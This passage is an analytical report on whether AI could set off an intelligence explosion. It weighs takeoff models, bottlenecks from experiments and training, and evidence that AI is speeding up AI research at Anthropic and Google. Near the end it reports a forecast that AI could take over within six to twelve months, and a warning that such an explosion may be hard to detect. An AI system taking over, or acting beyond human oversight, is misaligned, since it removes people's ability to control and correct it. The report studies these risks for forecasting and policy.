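This example supports him less than it seems to. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so r is about 5. Davidson's estimates for the price of computing power are similar, at about 7 over the long run and 5 for recent AI chips. Research can become much harder while r stays far above the dividing line, as long as the researchers improve faster than the research gets harder. The figure for chips is probably too high, though, since manufacturers also learned from experience and gained from producing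 on a larger scale. Much of the money also went on experiments, which clever AI researchers might still have to pay for.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he questions how long fast growth would last. A well-known model from 1960 closely fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied that population would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A thousandfold gain in software, or about 10 doublings, has a precedent, since computer vision went through about 13 doublings in the decade that Erdil and his co-authors studied. But hardware and the number of researchers were both growing throughout that decade.

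He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. This is partly a matter of units. In the Stockfish estimates, every 99 rating points counts as a doubling, so the same progress is linear in one measure and exponential in the other. By that count, a thousandfold gain in chess is about 1,000 rating points, which is enough to win nearly every game but doesn't make a player a thousand times more intelligent in any obvious sense.

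### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

The simple model treats research as thinking alone. But AI researchers also run experiments, which take computing power, and a very large number of AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of hardware would soon have to wait for it. Thorstad takes a general form of this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

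How much this would slow the loop depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Better software lets the same hardware run more experiments of a given size. If small experiments remain informative, researchers can run more of them as efficiency improves, and the loop continues much as before. But researchers may learn little from systems far smaller than the best current one. In that case, even as software improves and the best systems become more capable, each informative experiment takes as much hardware as before, and the number of experiments stays fixed.

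In that case there is no feedback, and research accumulates at a constant rate. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so doublings slow down however high r is. At r = 2, if the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about six years, compared with 3.3 months when only thinking counts. How far thinking can replace computing power therefore matters as much as r.

The evidence on this is indirect. Forethought points to OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also find bugs before experiments start, stop experiments as soon as the results are clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing. But researchers may have made quick progress in the past because each new generation of hardware opened up new easy ideas. The Stockfish estimate can't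 settle the matter because it measures effort by counting tests, which use computing power as well as people's ideas. Eth and Davidson call the question open and suggest studying whether past advances depended on growing hardware.

Training is a separate source of delay. The most capable systems take months to train, so a better design doesn't immediately become a better researcher. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit into eight. Training would therefore delay an explosion more than prevent it, as long as developers can keep shortening the runs while r stays above 1. The months needed for training make a takeoff within minutes or days very unlikely with current methods, but one within a year or two remains possible.

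### Forecasts of the length of takeoff

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI from the point at which it can do all of a leading company's coding to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. The model includes limits on computing power for experiments, so automating coding helps less and less. Research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, can keep the loop accelerating.

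In the median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling in the speed of research takes 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model. The doublings become shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. In the group's earlier model, used for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. The group's estimate of r thus fell from above 1 to below 1 within a year, mostly because the group changed its method.

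The new method also rests on thin evidence. To estimate how quickly taste will improve, the forecasters looked at how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, but that speed can vary a lot, as chess and image recognition show. They describe many of the model's other inputs as intuitive guesses.

A takeoff can still be fast when taste alone doesn't sustain it, because computing power keeps growing. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would do so in under three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time needed to train each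 new system to the model, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusted the model less on takeoff than on when AI would automate coding. At the end of 2025 he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs, and he expected little evidence either way in 2026.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has published a much simpler model, with eight inputs instead of 33. It leaves out the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the fastest scenarios. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for 99% automation. In most of the model's simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. That is between 10 and 23 doublings in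 about nine years, counting from early 2026. Epoch estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a rate that would give 13 or 14 doublings in nine years. The low end of METR's range is therefore slower than the recent past, and the high end is about 1.7 times as fast.

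## Evidence from AI research today: measured speed-up and researchers' expectations

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, so people can observe the feedback loop as well as model it. Reports on this loop often confuse three quantities: how much of the research work AI does, how much it speeds up research, and how much faster AI's capabilities rise. If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly, research still goes at most twice as fast. If better software accounts for half of the growth in capabilities and more hardware for the rest, doubling the pace of software research raises the overall pace by only 50 percent. Grace's question is about the growth of capabilities, which can speed up only slightly even when AI does a large share of the research work.

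### How much of the work AI does

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

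These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which may be a small or a large part of all research. The rate could rise because agents improve or because people learn what to give them, and it could stall if people give better agents harder work. In OpenAI's earlier figures, which ran to August, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful had needed human intervention. The newsletter The Rundown AI also pointed out that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

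Counts of code give higher numbers but are weaker evidence about research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent, and that human developers review the code. At Anthropic, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

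For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the quality of the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These weaknesses resemble a lack of research taste, which some growth models require for the loop to keep accelerating.

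The tasks AI can handle inside companies also appear to be much shorter than benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, would predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from how people choose tasks to delegate, but a forecast that treats benchmark results as a measure of office work will probably overestimate how much AI helps.

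### How much faster research goes

The cleanest way to measure how AI affects the speed of work is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, though the margins of error on both figures included no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the estimates probably understate the benefit. The agents of late 2026 are much stronger than the tools in either trial, so the percentages are out of date.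 But the finding that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect is still a reason to be cautious about staff's reports of their own productivity.

The reported gains have become very large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's claim, from earlier in 2026, of a fourfold gain. It interprets this as AI helping as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Kwa (2026) instead tried to infer the gain from Anthropic's code. Kwa is a METR researcher, but was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. Every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That condition may well not hold, because AI makes it easy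 to write long code.

Google's statements appear to conflict. In October, Google's safety report for one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in late November.

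Kavukcuoglu used that phrase to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but a faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster research, since several versions can come from the same work. The October report deserves more weight than the November remark because it describes an assessment of the whole research process, while the remark came without a measurement.

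Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, expects people to remain the bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. People would still have to do the work that connects those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver products only moderately faster. This is a good reason not to assume that speed rises as much as the share of automated tasks. It is weaker support for the forecast that people will remain the bottleneck, because developers are also trying to train AI to decide what to do next.

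### How fast capabilities rise

Two public measures of AI capability began rising faster before AI could do much research. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the original 2025 study, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months among models from 2024 and 2025. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

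That change came as companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason at length. The change shows that the pace of AI progress can nearly double without much help from AI, so an upward bend on a graph isn't enough to show a feedback loop. Later bends are harder to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

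The most direct evidence on Grace's question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

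Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

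METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the study, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can check the 1.9 figure to some extent, but they have to take the 80 percent estimate, which matters more here, largely on trust.

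Google's internal capability index, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. If AI doubled the pace at one leading company and made no clear difference at another, the companies may use AI differently, or at least one of the measurements is wrong.

If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

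- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If computing power grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, allowing for doubt about how much of the change is due to AI.
- Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
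- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace for several months, the gain in labour has to keep growing, and may now be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it is only modest support, because developers in the 2025 trial judged their own speed so badly. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling cannot establish that the acceleration compounds, since a loop with r below 1 can also produce a period of faster progress.

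Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up research. Tadepalli's formula makes the pace of software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. When Tadepalli counts the extra research compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

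The distinction affects how long the acceleration can last. AI labour can grow as software improves, but a company can move computing power from other uses into research only until none is left to move. After that, research compute can't grow faster than the company's total supply. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic can't easily repeat part of its doubling.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. This makes it less likely that bigger training runs explain the faster progress. It also strengthens the possible feedback loop, because faster software research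 raises capabilities more when software is the main source of growth.

But companies also find better methods by hiring more researchers and running more experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So algorithms could account for a rising share of progress even if the feedback loop is weak. The clearest sign of a strong loop would be progress that keeps speeding up while computing power and staff grow no faster than before.

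### The jump in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

AI Impacts' method can convert the count into years, and this report does so roughly, using the published totals. At the average rate of 1992–2025, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. They took half a year, so mathematics moved at least 33 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts would count that as a discontinuity, but not a large one. The result depends on the choice of trend, as it did for the Great Eastern. The highest total in any year before 2026 was four solutions, and at that rate the jump is only about seven and a half years.

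The number of problems AI solves can jump without a jump in AI's ability, let alone a fast feedback loop. If AI improves steadily, it will at some point become good enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it may then solve many of them at around the same time, much as steady gains in range suddenly let aeroplanes compete for the Atlantic record. Companies may also have spent far more on these problems than mathematicians ever could. And most of the solutions don't feed back into AI progress, because a proof in pure mathematics usually does nothing to improve the next AI system.

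AI's own measures show a much smaller change. METR estimates that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, which puts its models about one year ahead of their earlier trend. AI Impacts would not record an advance that small as a discontinuity, but it can evidently be enough to change another field abruptly.

### What researchers expect

Grace led three large surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, which was between about 15 and 21 percent of those invited. Only some respondents saw each question.

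The surveys asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In all three surveys, the median answer was 41–60 percent. Answers varied widely. In 2016, 12 percent of respondents put the chance above 80 percent, 26 percent put it at 20 percent or less, and the rest were split fairly evenly among the three bands in between.

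Respondents were also asked to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years. The median answer was 10 percent in each survey. For thirty years, it was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the later surveys. Vastly cheaper machines counted as vastly better, so even the 10 percent isn't purely a forecast of greater intelligence.

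The two sets of answers are compatible, since technological progress could become ten times faster over five years without AI leaving people far behind within two. But small changes in wording can change such answers a lot. In 2023 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply was 2047, while the median date for the similar-sounding event of machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. Publishing papers on AI also doesn't give researchers special knowledge of r. The surveys do show that many specialists took the argument seriously well before companies could measure any speed-up, and that specialists never came close to agreeing on it.

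Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found a similar division. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but their predictions differed on what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself.

METR's assessment has since changed some forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's earlier view allowed for continuous growth that becomes extremely fast, so his new forecast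 is less of a reversal than it may seem. It carries some weight because he long resisted arguments for a sudden leap. But forecasters who revise their views after the same heavily redacted report do not add independent evidence to it.

### Comparison with Grace's picture

Much of Grace's picture fits 2026 well, as AI performs at around human level on various tasks and contributes to AI research. She also imagined a speed-up of a familiar size, which fits Google's October findings that AI wrote most of the code there but the overall pace hardly changed.

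Anthropic is the difficult case. A doubling in the pace of progress would not be new, since the pace of the Epoch index nearly doubled in 2024 for reasons other than AI, and the records for superconductors sped up far more after 1987. It would be new for AI to cause most of a doubling and then cause another soon afterwards. METR's report supports the first part with evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see, and the second has not yet happened. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, warns that an explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, and recommends that companies share more indicators of how far they have automated their research.
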